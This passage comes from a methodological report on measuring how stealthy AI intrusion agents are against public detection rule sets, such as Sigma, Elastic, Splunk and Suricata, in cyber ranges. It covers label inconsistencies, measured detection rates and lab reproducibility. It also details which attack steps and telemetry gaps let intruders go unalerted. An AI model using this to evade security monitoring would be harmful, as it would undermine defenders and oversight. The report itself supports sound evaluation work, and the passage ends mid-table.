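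All three sets covered 88 of the techniques, and 24 appeared in none of them. Eight of those 24 are preparations an attacker makes before entering the target's network, so a range that starts the agent inside that network does not test them.

The number of rules per technique varies far more than the percentages suggest:

| Technique or sub-technique | Sigma | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|---|
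| Running commands through PowerShell | 181 | 7 | 32 |
| Reading passwords from the Windows login process | 75 | 10 | 14 |
| Scanning for services on the network | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Clearing Windows event logs | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Sending stolen data over the attacker's command channel | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Logging in to another machine over SSH | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Breaking out of a container into its host | 0 | 6 | 0 |

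Some of these differences come from how specific the rules' labels are. "Remote Services", the technique of logging in to other machines over services meant for remote access, has 34 Elastic rules and 3 Sigma rules. Its sub-technique for Windows file shares has 6 Elastic rules and 33 Sigma rules. Which rule set looks stronger therefore depends on whether they are compared by technique or by sub-technique.

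MITRE's table does not include Emerging Threats Open. Virkud and colleagues found that ATT&CK labels were far less common in public rule sets for network traffic than in rules for individual machines. A low coverage figure for a network rule set would therefore reflect how its rules are labelled more than what they detect.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has since proposed going beyond the coloured charts that organisations use to display technique coverage. According to CTID's *Blog Posts*, its Summiting the Pyramid project adds two measures, "implementation coverage" and "detection quality", to show how deep and how effective the detection is.

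### One threat, several labels

Virkud and colleagues also tested whether vendors agree on labels when they try to detect the same threat. They searched the commercial rules for named malware, attacker groups, campaigns and software vulnerabilities, and found 37 threats that appeared in at least two sets. For 19 of these threats, no two vendors shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one of the 37. Across all 37 threats, the vendors agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

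The vendors disagreed most on the nine threats that appeared in all three rule sets, where they agreed on 4 of 141 labels. Rules for the criminal group FIN7 had nine technique labels in Splunk, three in Elastic and two in Carbon Black, with no overlap.

These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency. A group like FIN7 does many things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. Rules that match the same activity are better evidence, and the researchers found several. For example, one command associated with the attack tool Meterpreter would trigger a rule in each of the three sets. Elastic and Carbon Black label their rules as manipulation of an access token, which lets an intruder act as another user. Splunk labels its rule as use of a command interpreter and as creation or modification of a system process. Both choices are reasonable, since the first describes what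 the intruder gains and the second describes how.

Labels can disagree even within one company's rules. Splunk had two overlapping rules for the same Windows vulnerability, one broader than the other, and labeled them with different techniques.

When the researchers shared their results with MITRE, one staff member argued that this diversity in labels might be a good thing. It could plausibly help an experienced analyst who reads a label as a hint about what an alert might mean, but it does not help a tester who counts labels.

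### What has changed since version 11

ATT&CK has grown since the study, to 227 techniques in version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). If Splunk still covered 100 techniques, its coverage would have fallen from 52% to 44% even if it had removed no rules. The new version also adds techniques that involve AI, so rule sets frozen before October cannot include labels for them.

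Version 18 of ATT&CK also changed how MITRE publishes detection advice, replacing the notes under each technique with separate entries called Detection Strategies and Analytics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A strategy gives the general approach to detecting a technique, while analytics are specific to a platform, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). Lex Crumpton, who leads MITRE's defensive work on ATT&CK, called the change "nothing short of a complete restructuring" in MITRE's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*.

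This makes part of Virkud and colleagues' explanation for the 53 gaps outdated, because they relied on the old notes when they judged detection methods ineffective or vague. Version 18 had 691 detection strategies, as many as its techniques and sub-techniques combined. One was for rogue hardware, which the researchers had thought software on the machine couldn't detect. A published strategy doesn't prove that detection works, but someone repeating the exercise today might classify the gaps differently.

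Version 19 caused the most trouble for old labels. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for avoiding detection, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or breaking defences. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes the consequences:

- Stealth took over TA0005, the identifying number of Defense Evasion, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112.
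- MITRE merged the technique "Impair Defenses" (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers.
- A few other techniques moved to tactics such as Lateral Movement.

Elastic updates the labels on its own rules automatically, but each alert keeps the label its rule had at the time. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about disabling security software together with new alerts about hiding files. Anyone who used that label to track an agent's stealth from 2025 to 2026 would have mixed the two behaviors.

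The same problem occurs at the level of techniques. MITRE's 2024 table lists the clearing of Windows event logs as T1070.001, but Roth's Sigma rule for a cleared Security log now has the label T1685.005. If one laboratory used a snapshot from before the change and another used a later one, they could get identical alerts for an agent that cleared the log but report them under different techniques. Each laboratory should therefore state the ATT&CK version along with its snapshot.

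### How one lookup produces two stealth results

Virkud and colleagues describe a harmless command that triggers rules in both Elastic and Splunk. It uses nslookup, a standard Windows program, to look up a website's internet address. Both companies had a rule for nslookup because attackers have misused it, and the two rules had almost the same conditions. But Elastic labelled its rule with the command and control tactic (communicating with machines under the attacker's control), while Splunk labelled its rule with exfiltration (taking data out of the network).

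Suppose an agent uses nslookup to find a company's mail server, which is discovery. It then opens a command channel and copies files out, and neither step triggers an alert. Laboratory A uses Elastic's rules, laboratory B uses Splunk's, and both report results by the tactic labeled on each alert.

| Tactic | What happened | Laboratory A reports | Laboratory B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Lookup triggered an alert | Undetected | Undetected |
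| Command and control | No alert | Detected | Undetected |
| Exfiltration | No alert | Undetected | Detected |

Both laboratories would report that the agent evaded detection in two of the three tactics. But A would conclude that the agent is good at stealing data undetected, and B that it is bad at this, even though neither detector detected the theft. Neither laboratory would realize that its rules had detected the discovery, the only activity they caught.

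### Labelling the agent's actions instead

A tester can avoid this by labelling what the agent did and ignoring the labels on the rules. The software that runs the agent can save every command with its time and output, which gives the tester a full account of the agent's actions that defenders rarely have for a real intruder.

Two people should go through this record separately, without seeing the alerts, and label each action with a tactic and a technique from one stated version of ATT&CK. They should then resolve any disagreements and publish the list. The agent's output often helps show why it took an action. In the example, it would show that the agent wanted the mail server's address, so both people would probably label the lookup as discovery.

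The next task is to join each alert to the action that caused it, using three pieces of information:

- The host is the machine on which the activity took place.
- The time should be that of the logged event, because the alert may come much later.
- The process is the running program that caused the event. One command may start several programs, so the tester may have to trace a process back through the programs that started it. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the tester should check the start time as well.

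Suppose the agent runs its lookup on machine WS-07 at 14:03, as process 4312. Elastic raises an alert at 14:05. Splunk, which runs its search every hour, raises one at 15:00. Both alerts refer to process 4312 on WS-07 at 14:03, so both belong to the lookup. Laboratories A and B would now both report that the rules detected the discovery and missed the other two actions.

Some alerts are harder to match to the agent's actions. A Suricata alert contains addresses and ports but normally no process, so the tester must find the matching connection in the machine's logs to see which program opened it. If the agent runs a command on a second machine, the login session connects the two. An alert for ten failed logins belongs to all ten attempts. Alerts that match no action need a closer look, since they may come from ordinary activity or from a gap in the agent's record.

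Labelling actions still requires judgement, and two laboratories might label the same action differently. But within one test the same label applies to every rule set, so the result doesn't change if rule writers at Elastic and Splunk disagree on a label. The method also works for Emerging Threats signatures that have no ATT&CK label. When MITRE changes its catalogue, the laboratory only has to update its list of actions, not the rules in its snapshot.

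The published list should keep every action in order, even if the stealth score later groups some actions or leaves them out of its denominator. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to an AI-run espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack, and a count of techniques would not show that.

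## Which parts of a real intrusion do the rules miss?

Detection rules miss most of the individual steps in an intrusion, although a whole intrusion rarely passes without any alert. In the most detailed public measurement, *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) ran scripted attacks on a small Linux network, and only 43 of the 243 attack steps (18%) triggered an alert of at least low severity. They used Suricata and Wazuh, an open-source security monitor with its own rules, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Sigma, Elastic or Splunk. Still, 18% is far below the 48% to 79% of techniques for which those three sets had a labelled rule in October 2022.

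The scripts ran a fixed list of commands and could not react to a detector. If an AI agent had left the same logs, a careless tester might have called it stealthy in four out of five steps.

### Three causes of silence

When an agent's action triggers no alert, there are three possible causes:

- There was no telemetry. No machine or sensor recorded the action, or the record never reached the software that runs the rules.
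- There was no rule. The record arrived, but no rule in the snapshot addressed that kind of action.
- There was a rule, but it did not match. The rule addressed the action and the log it reads was available, yet its condition did not hold.

Suppose an agent reads the file where a Linux server stores its users' scrambled passwords, and the rule set raises no alert. If nobody switched on the server's audit log, which records program starts and access to chosen files, the cause is missing telemetry. If the log recorded the read but the rule set covers only changes to the file, the cause is a missing rule. If the log recorded the read and the set has a rule for it, the third cause applies.

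The first two causes come from the laboratory's set-up and would help a clumsy agent as much as a stealthy one. Only a failed match can be evidence of stealth, because in the other two cases the detector had no chance to catch the agent. However, an agent may itself cause missing telemetry by stopping a log or a sensor. The tester should list stopping it as a separate action and check whether any rule caught it.

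A match may also fail because of the rule itself. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour et al., 2026) points out that a Sigma rule contains assumptions about the telemetry of one particular attack. Even small differences between environments can make a correct rule unusable. For example, Bencherchali had to make two Sigma rules allow for extra spaces.

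A control run can separate stealth from a faulty rule. The tester repeats the action on the same machine in its plainest form, for example with one of the small scripted attacks that frack113 paired with Sigma rules. If the rule misses the control too, the rule or the logging is at fault. If it matches the control but not the agent's version, the agent did something that made the action harder for that rule to detect. The agent may have done this by accident, so the tester should check whether the same difference appears in other runs.

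Whether a missed action is classed as "no rule" or "no match" depends on what counts as a rule for that action. A rule may have the right ATT&CK label but describe a different way of carrying out the technique from the one the agent chose. Testers should go by the rule's condition and class such a case as "no rule". If they went by a broad label, they would mistake gaps in the rule set for stealth by the agent.

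### Which stages could each set see?

An intruder might break into a web application and run commands on the Linux server behind it, then find a password there and use it to log in to other machines. From those machines, the intruder could reach the company's Windows domain, the central system that manages its accounts and computers, and then its cloud account. Finally, the intruder could copy data out over an encrypted connection.

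| Stage | Telemetry that could show it | Sigma, Elastic, Splunk | Emerging Threats Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | Web access log, program starts on the server, web traffic | Yes | Yes, if the sensor sees the traffic unencrypted |
| Linux server | Audit log or EDR records | Yes | Only what crosses the network, such as scans and unencrypted downloads |
| Stolen credentials | Login records | Yes | Very little |
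| Windows domain | Security logs from workstations and domain servers, internal traffic | Yes | Partly, if the sensor sees internal traffic |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider's activity log | Yes | No |
| Data leaving over an encrypted connection | Program starts, connection records, traffic | Partly | Partly: addresses and volume, but not content |

A "yes" means only that the set can read a suitable data source. The laboratory still has to collect the data, and the set still needs a rule that matches.

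The first stage was an attack on the web application. One of Landauer and colleagues' scripts scanned a web server for weaknesses, and the scanner's name appeared repeatedly in the access log. The scan triggered alerts from both Suricata and Wazuh, at every severity. The break-in that followed was much less obvious in the access log, where it looked like ordinary requests for the application's main page. The audit log held better evidence because it recorded the web server's account starting a command shell. A laboratory that collected only web logs would therefore have had little evidence of the break-in, even though the scan was easy to see.

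The audit log was also the best source for what happened on the Linux servers. Landauer and colleagues searched the logs for traces of the commands their scripts had run. They found traces in the audit log for 115 of the 243 steps, and in other logs for fewer than 50. Many Linux servers run without detailed audit logging, so the log-based rules would have much less data to match there.

Even a good log may record the same action in different ways. In three scenarios, the scripts read the server's password file with the same command but over a different kind of connection each time. The audit log contained the whole command in one scenario, and the file's name but not the command in another. In the third, the command appeared in the login records. A rule that reads only one of these records may match in one scenario and not in the others.

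The use of stolen credentials is difficult for any rule to detect. The server records a successful login, just as it would for the account's owner, without the many failures that password guessing produces within seconds. Rules have to rely on context, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine, and a newly built range has no login history for comparison.

In a Windows domain, the three log-based sets have the most data to check, because workstations and domain servers can record logins, program starts and changes to accounts. The traffic Suricata can inspect depends on where its sensor is in the network. Three network detection specialists surveyed in *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) considered the sensor's position a critical factor. A sensor at the edge of the network observes traffic to and from the internet, but it may miss an intruder moving between two machines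 inside.

Emerging Threats Open most clearly misses changes to a cloud account. These changes take place on the provider's systems, and the instructions for them arrive over an encrypted connection that may not start in the company's network. Only the provider's activity log records them. Sigma, Elastic and Splunk have rules for these logs, but a range without a simulated cloud service produces no such logs.

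Encryption hides the content of stolen data from Suricata, but not the addresses, timing or amount of traffic. An Emerging Threats signature can still match if the data goes to a server that Proofpoint already lists as malicious. Records on the machine may show which program opened the connection. Neither the encrypted traffic nor these records show what data left the network, so a large upload to a storage service may be theft or a backup.

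### How much did the rules catch in recorded attacks?

Landauer and colleagues built seven attack scenarios that cover 81 ATT&CK techniques, and ran them with variations 34 times in total. For each scenario, they rebuilt the network from scratch, let it settle for 15 minutes, and ran the attack scripts while it was otherwise idle. They collected logs from 18 kinds of source and removed every record that also appeared in the ten minutes before the attack, so the remaining records were probably due to the attacker. Suricata and Wazuh ran with their default rules.

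| Result | Attack steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No log records | 45 | 18.5% |
| Log records, but no alert | 135 | 55.6% |
| Informational Wazuh alert only | 20 | 8.2% |
| Alert of low, medium or high severity | 43 | 17.7% |

The first row corresponds to missing telemetry. Some of those 45 steps were preparations outside the monitored network, where no detector could have observed them. The second row combines missing rules with rules that failed to match, and the published counts don't separate the two. Landauer and colleagues suggest that one reason for the missing alerts is that many attack commands closely resemble ordinary administration, so rule authors deliberately leave them uncovered to avoid false alarms. That would place many of the 135 steps under "no rule".

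The 18% could be too high or too low for other networks. Landauer and colleagues chose techniques that MITRE's detection advice suggested would leave traces, which favours the detectors. On the other hand, their filter may have deleted some traces of the attacks, and they used default rules, which a good security team would adapt to its network. The test covered only Linux, so it provides no evidence about the Windows techniques that many Sigma, Elastic and Splunk rules address.

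This is still the closest thing to a measured detection rate for Emerging Threats Open. *CAM-LDS* includes sample Suricata alerts from a step in which the attacker downloaded ransomware, and they begin with "ET", the prefix for the free rule set. Suricata raised alerts of low to high severity for more steps than Wazuh did, but the 43 steps include those that only Wazuh caught. The rate for Emerging Threats Open alone is therefore at most 18%.

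The best evidence on Sigma comes from *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), which compiles alerts from several recorded attacks and labels each as caused by the attack or by harmless activity. Three of the recordings have both Sigma and Suricata alerts. A fourth, the AIT Alert Data Set, has Wazuh alerts in place of the Sigma ones.

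| Recording | Attack | Alerts from logs: caused by attack / all | Suricata alerts: caused by attack / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE | Eight-day intrusion into a company network | 51 / 1,819 (Sigma) | 2 / about 130,000 |
| SOCBED | Half-hour espionage attack in eight steps | 36 / 172 (Sigma) | 138 / 170 |
| APT29 emulation | MITRE's imitation of a state-sponsored group | 13,612 / 13,861 (Sigma) | 142 / 453 |
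| AIT Alert Data Set | Attack on a small company's servers | 7,661 / 23,116 (Wazuh) | 44 / 9,186 |

These figures count alerts rather than attack steps, so we can't tell from them how much of each attack the rules missed. During the APT29 emulation, Sigma rules raised more than 13,000 correct alerts in about 20 minutes, but at most 60 different rules produced them. A few actions could have triggered nearly all of these alerts, and many other steps could have triggered none.

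The table shows that neither type of detector is reliably better. Sigma had many more correct alerts than Suricata for the APT29 emulation, but far fewer for SOCBED. Suricata's own results also varied widely. In the SOCBED recording, 81% of its alerts came from the attack, while in DEDALE, whose test network is an extended version of SOCBED's, almost none did. Uetz and colleagues left DEDALE's Suricata alerts out of their analysis because only two were correct, too few for stable results. If an agent had carried out DEDALE's eight-day intrusion, testers who looked only at network alerts would have had to find those two among 130,000.

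Every detector in the table raised at least two correct alerts, so none of these intrusions went completely undetected. Similarly, *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) reports that Suricata raised alerts for 7 of 8 representative attacks (88%) in CICIDS2017, a widely used set of recorded traffic. This is compatible with Landauer and colleagues' 18%, because one alert was enough to count a whole attack as detected in the 2019 study.

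A simple calculation shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose each step independently has an 18% chance of triggering an alert. An intrusion of 13 steps, the length of one of Landauer and colleagues' scenarios, would then trigger at least one alert 92% of the time:

1 − (1 − 43/243)¹³ ≈ 0.92

The steps of a real intrusion are not independent, since scanning may set off several alerts and quiet exploration none. But the reports "the rules detected 92% of intrusions" and "the rules missed 82% of steps" could describe the same attacks.

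### Where no figure exists

There appears to be no published rate, step by step, for Sigma, Elastic or Splunk rules over a recorded intrusion.

| Rule set | Closest public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Uetz and colleagues' counts of correct and false alerts | The number of attack steps that raised no alert |
| Elastic | Labels and the rules themselves | Any detection rate on a shared recording |
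| Splunk | Replays of recorded attacks, which check one rule at a time | The share of a whole intrusion that the rules catch |
| Emerging Threats Open | Landauer and colleagues' combined result with Wazuh | A separate rate, and any rate for Windows or cloud attacks |

Each recording that Splunk replays contains an attack that the rule's author wanted to catch, so Splunk should expect a high pass rate. This is not a detection rate for real intrusions, because it doesn't account for steps for which nobody wrote a rule.

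Laboratories could fill some of these gaps with existing data, without running a new attack. *Cyber Attack Manifestations* (Austrian Institute of Technology, 2026) offers Landauer and colleagues' logs and network traffic as a free download, with every attack labelled by technique. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) describes the logs behind the AIT Alert Data Set, which come from eight simulated companies. They include web, login, audit and network records, and each line caused by an attack is labelled. For Windows, *Windows APT 2025* (Mozaffari, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha, 2026) records 36 scenarios modelled on known attacker groups.

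Little other suitable material exists. Uetz and colleagues found only one existing set of alerts, the AIT Alert Data Set, with enough correct and false alerts for their purposes, and had to create or extend the rest. None of the recordings in their table covers an intruder's move into a cloud account, and Landauer and colleagues excluded cloud-specific techniques. *CAM-LDS* also covers only one technique for taking data out of a network. The last two stages of the generic intrusion therefore have the least evidence.

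### Rules that never match

Real networks provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody has a full list of the attacker's actions. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examines about 30 million Suricata alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. The SOC used public, commercial and home-made rules, about 290,000 counting each revision separately. The paper also covers the SOC's reports on 42 incidents, each with at least one successful attack step.

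The vast majority of the rules never matched anything, and a small minority produced most of the alerts. Most signatures describe a specific threat, and most threats never reach a particular network, so a lack of matches doesn't mean the unused rules were bad. The same will be true in a cyber range, where a snapshot of tens of thousands of signatures may contain only a few dozen that could match anything the agent does.

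In a real SOC, the rules that contributed most to finding incidents used simple indicators of compromise, such as the address of a server that attackers are known to use. These rules may be unable to match in a closed range, because the agent's command server usually has an address that the range's builders made up, which no public list of malicious servers will include. An agent that triggers few network alerts in a range could trigger more on the internet if its server or tools were already publicly listed as malicious, but it might not if it set up a new server and wrote its own tools.

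Teuwen and Zambon also found that both new and old rules were important for coverage. Proofpoint disables some old signatures by default, so a laboratory that keeps the default settings may detect fewer attacks as well as get fewer unwanted alerts.

Rule authors can't close the gaps just by writing broader rules. They expected rules that matched a general feature of malicious behaviour to catch more attacks, but these rules also caused significantly more unnecessary work for analysts. This trade-off is probably one reason why so many attack steps are logged but trigger no alert.

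The SOC said it had reported every incident, but it based this on what its customers had told it. An intrusion that neither the SOC nor the customer noticed would not appear in the data, so the study can show which rules helped to find the 42 incidents but not how many others went unnoticed.

### Chained attacks and single alerts

Even when rules catch several steps of an intrusion, they may not show that the steps belong together. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes a study of this problem by Shen and colleagues, who analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors. The results came from MITRE's evaluations, in which vendors test their commercial security products against imitations of known attacker groups. Shen and colleagues found that the products split multi-step attacks into alerts about single steps, and that a single alert did not provide enough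 confidence for a response. They concluded that products need to connect alerts along the path of the attack.

The study examined commercial products, and Prinos and Brush note that vendors don't disclose the changes they make to improve their scores in these evaluations. Products in normal use may therefore do worse. The open rule sets probably share the weakness, since most of their rules match one log record or one connection at a time. Each set nevertheless has some way to join steps:

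- Besides its sequence rules, Elastic has rules that read other rules' alerts, for example to find a machine with alerts under several ATT&CK tactics. These depend on the labels being right.
- Splunk's accumulated risk points can connect steps hours apart without specifying their order.
- Sigma's format allows correlation rules, which count or order the matches of other rules. Few rules in the SigmaHQ collection use it, and the software that runs them has to support it.
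- The marks that Suricata signatures leave usually stay within one connection, but Teuwen and Zambon note that some carry over to others.

None of these would follow the generic intrusion from the web application to the cloud account. The intruder changes machine, account and platform, and each change breaks the link that most joining rules depend on. Splunk comes closest because it can assign risk points to a user as well as a machine. But if the intruder steals a second user's password, Splunk splits the points between the two users.

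Combining alerts can still help pick out an attack. Uetz and colleagues tested several ways to rank alerts, including some based on the ideas behind Splunk's risk scores. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct alert above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by the rules' own severity scored 0.72 on average over eight sets of alerts. Ranking by the number of different rules that matched for the same machine or network address within about an hour scored 0.87. A weighted combination of five methods scored 0.92, even on alerts that weren't used to set the weights.

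The difference was especially large for the eight-day intrusion in DEDALE. Ranking its Sigma alerts by severity scored 0.53, little better than chance, while counting the different rules triggered over a day scored 0.99. The individual alerts were unremarkable, but harmless activity on one machine rarely triggered so many different rules. A tester who looked only for high-severity alerts could have wrongly concluded that this attack was stealthy.

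These methods can only rank existing alerts, and 180 of the 243 steps in Landauer and colleagues' attacks raised none. No method that uses alerts alone could have recovered those steps. The alternative is to reconstruct the attack from the logs themselves. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents this task in 450 cases, some of them built from the *CAM-LDS* recordings. The agents had the defenders' logs but no clues about the attack, and even advanced systems with several cooperating agents struggled to reconstruct complete attack chains.

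## What must be fixed before two laboratories get the same alerts?

Two laboratories can expect the same alerts from the same attack only if they match everything that affects how an event becomes an alert. This includes the logging on each machine, the log field names, the translation of the rules, when the rules run and anything left over from earlier tests. Most mismatches produce no error message and usually remove alerts, which makes the agent look stealthier than it was.

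### Where the chain can differ

| Link | What varies | Typical effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Which events each machine records, and in how much detail | Rules for the missing events raise no alerts |
| Parsing | How the collector splits a record into fields, and the names it gives them | A query checks a field that isn't there |
| Sigma conversion | Version of the converter, and its field mapping | One rule becomes two different queries |
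| Rule selection | Rules switched on, and the lowest severity counted | Whole groups of alerts are missing |
| Exclusions | Accounts, programs or machines that the rules ignore | Alerts disappear at one laboratory only |
| Schedule | How often each rule runs, and how far back it searches | Events fall outside the search period |
| Suricata | Version, network variables and dropped packets | Signatures fail to load or cannot match |
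| Leftover state | Scores, histories and counters from earlier runs | Later runs raise more or fewer alerts |

A detection rule cannot match an event that no machine recorded. Windows does not log program starts by default, and logging the full command for each start requires a further setting. Many laboratories install Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records program starts and network connections in more detail. Two laboratories could therefore both report that they collected Windows logs when only one had recorded program starts.

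Sysmon and the Windows Security log use different names for the same information. Sysmon puts a program's path in the `Image` field, while the Security log puts it in `NewProcessName`. Sigma rules for program starts use the Sysmon names, so the converter needs a mapping that specifies which log the laboratory collects and each field's name in its SIEM. Two laboratories with different mappings can run the same converter on the same rule and get different queries.

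Both the developers and the users of a rule can add exclusions to it. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) describes a Splunk rule for PowerShell sessions that may have come from another machine. Splunk did not change the rule's condition for more than two years, then excluded a Microsoft tool for deploying software, and later some routine background services. Splunk also gives each detection an empty filter where customers can add their own exclusions, which a snapshot of the public rules does not include.

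Rules that run on a schedule can miss events at the end of a test and during replay. Splunk's hourly search for a cleared log leaves out the latest 10 minutes, so a laboratory that shuts down its SIEM as soon as the agent finishes will never search the last part of the attack. When a laboratory replays saved logs, a rule that searches the last 9 minutes may find nothing in records dated last year. The tester should run each rule over the dates of the recording, or move all the timestamps forward by the same amount.

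Suricata's `HOME_NET` variable matters more in a cyber range than in an office. It defines which addresses are inside the network, and Suricata treats all others as outside. By default, it includes every private address. Range builders often give all their machines private addresses, including the one the agent attacks from, so Suricata treats the agent as inside. Many signatures apply only to traffic from outside to inside, and these cannot match the agent's traffic. The laboratory should limit `HOME_NET` to the subnets it is defending. It should also read Suricata's start-up messages, because Suricata skips any signature that its version can't interpret and loads the rest.

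The SIEM must be reset between runs along with the attacked machines. Suppose one run leaves a server with 70 risk points in Splunk, and the next run starts three hours later. A single action worth 40 points takes the total to 110 and raises a notable event, which it would not have done in a fresh SIEM. Elastic's "new terms" rules tend to raise fewer alerts in the second run, because a value that appeared in the first is no longer new. Commercial EDR products can also carry alerts over between runs.

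### One renamed field

Suppose a Sigma rule matches when the `CommandLine` field, which holds the command that started a program, contains a certain word. Laboratories A and B both convert the rule with the standard mapping for Elastic, which renames the field to `process.command_line`. A's collector uses that name, but B loads its logs with a home-made script that stores the command under `winlog.event_data.CommandLine`.

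1. The agent runs the command, and Windows records it at both laboratories.
2. Both SIEMs receive the record with the full command in it.
3. Both SIEMs run the converted query, which checks `process.command_line`.
4. A's SIEM finds the word and raises an alert. B's finds no field of that name in any record. For this type of query, Elastic treats an absent field as a failed match and reports no error.

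B's testers then look into the missed action and find the record in the database and the rule in the snapshot, so they conclude that a rule addressed the action but didn't match it. Of the three causes of silence, only this one can be evidence of stealth.

The mistake affects every rule that reads the field. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions and A's rules catch eight of them, six by reading the command. B misses those six, so A reports a detection rate of 40% and B reports 10%, even though the agent behaved identically. A wrong field name can also add alerts. If an exclusion relies on the missing field, it never applies, and B gets false alarms that A does not.

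Rule authors also have trouble with field names. The histories that Long and Evans traced include that of a Splunk rule that matches when an Amazon cloud user creates an access key for somebody else. In July 2021, four consecutive versions alternated between `userName` and `userIdentity.userName`, with each reversal coming within hours. A laboratory whose logs had only one of those names could have received alerts from one version and none from the next. In 2022, a rewrite of the same rule briefly inverted its condition, so it would have matched users who created keys for themselves.

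### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test replays a recorded attack through the detector and checks that the expected alerts appear. The laboratory runs it before the agent starts:

1. Choose recordings that cover every log source the rules read, and a traffic recording for Suricata.
2. List the alerts that each recording should produce, with the rule, the machine and the time of the event.
3. Load the recordings through the same collector, parser and SIEM that the real test will use.
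4. Compare the alerts with the list. If one is missing, check whether the record arrived, then whether its fields have the names in the query, then whether the query finds it when run by hand.
5. Replay a recording of harmless activity and check that it raises no unexpected alerts.

Laboratory B would have found its mistake at the fourth step. Splunk's published recordings are an obvious source of attacks because each comes with a detection that should match it.

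Laboratories still need this test after rules convert successfully. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues generated variants of public Sigma rules, nearly all compiled into valid SIEM queries, but only about 92% detected the behaviour they targeted. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect analysts to check a newly written rule against local field mappings and run it on historical data before using it. A laboratory that installs thousands of rules at once has at least as much reason to make these checks.

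Few laboratories will have a recording for every rule. An easier check, which finds many of the faults in untested rules, is to list every field that the converted queries use and search the stored records for each one. A field that never appears is either misnamed or missing, and no rule that requires it can fire. The laboratory should fix such rules or list them as unavailable, and should not credit the agent with evading them.

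Replaying a recording can't show whether the range's own machines produce the logs, because the recording already contains them. To check this, the laboratory also needs to run a few simple scripted attacks on the live range.

### Forty runs of the same attack

Even a detector that passes these tests will not produce identical alerts every time. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) measured the remaining variation in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*. They designed SOCBED, the small simulated company network behind one of the recordings in the previous section, so that other researchers could rebuild it on an ordinary laptop. Scripts create every machine with fixed software versions. Simulated employees browse the web, exchange emails and edit files in a sequence that depends on a stored random seed. Automatic self-tests then check the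 machines, attacks, logging and clocks.

Uetz and colleagues ran one scripted espionage attack 40 times, ten times for each combination of two laptops and two logging set-ups. One set-up used Windows' default logging, and the other followed best practice, which mainly meant adding Sysmon and detailed PowerShell logs. Each run began from the same saved machines, which idled for 15 minutes before the attack. The researchers then applied Sigma rules to the Windows logs, collected the Suricata alerts from Emerging Threats signatures, and discarded alerts that the attack hadn't caused.

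| Attack step | Average alerts, default logging | Average alerts, best-practice logging |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and exploit the web server | about 124 | about 124 |
| Send an email with malware | 2 | 2 |
| Open the attachment | about 6 | about 6 |
| Capture the screen | 0 | 0 |
| Collect stored credentials | 0 | 1 |
| Search the network and download files | 0 | 0 |
| Download a backdoor | 3 | 7 |
| Make the backdoor start automatically | 0 | 2 |
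| Run the backdoor | 0 | 0 |
| **Steps detected** | **4 of 9** | **6 of 9** |

Sigma raised no alerts under default logging, and all the improvement came from Sigma. The number of detected steps grew by half, but total alerts grew by only about 5%, from roughly 135 to 142. A laboratory that compared total alerts would hardly have noticed that half of its detector had not been working.

The number of detected steps was also more repeatable than the number of alerts. It was the same in all 20 runs with default logging, and in all 20 with best-practice logging. The number of Suricata alerts varied slightly, and the average for two signatures differed between the laptops by more than chance would explain. Uetz and colleagues suspect dropped packets, because Suricata failed to process 0.001% to 0.3% of the traffic. Laboratories can mostly avoid this by saving the traffic to a file and running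 Suricata on it afterwards, so that Suricata doesn't have to keep up with live traffic.

Ordinary Windows activity varied more than the attack did. Although every run started from the same saved machines and followed a script, the counts of some common events differed clearly from run to run. The benign baseline will therefore vary too, and a laboratory should measure it several times.

Published counts for SOCBED also show how hard it is to compare results after the fact. The 2026 compilation in the previous section lists 36 correct Sigma alerts for an attack on this network, compared with about 7 per run here. Readers can't tell from the counts alone whether the attack, the logging or the rules had changed.

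### Why store the raw telemetry?

A laboratory can correct a wrong field name or apply a different snapshot of the rules later, without running the agent again, only if it keeps the logs and traffic and not just the alerts.

Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) used stored telemetry this way in *CTI-REALM*, though to test AI models as defenders. They ran attacks on real Linux machines and cloud services, and saved one to three days of records from each of 12 log sources. They then asked 16 model configurations to write detection rules using the same records, so chance differences between attack runs could not make the task easier for one model than for another.

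For intrusion agents, storage also separates changes in the agent from changes in the detector. Suppose a laboratory tests one agent in 2026 and its successor in 2027, each time with the latest rules. The rules detect 8 actions in both tests, and the laboratory concludes that the new agent is no stealthier. It then applies both snapshots to both sets of logs:

| Agent | Actions detected by the 2026 rules | Actions detected by the 2027 rules |
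|---|---|---|
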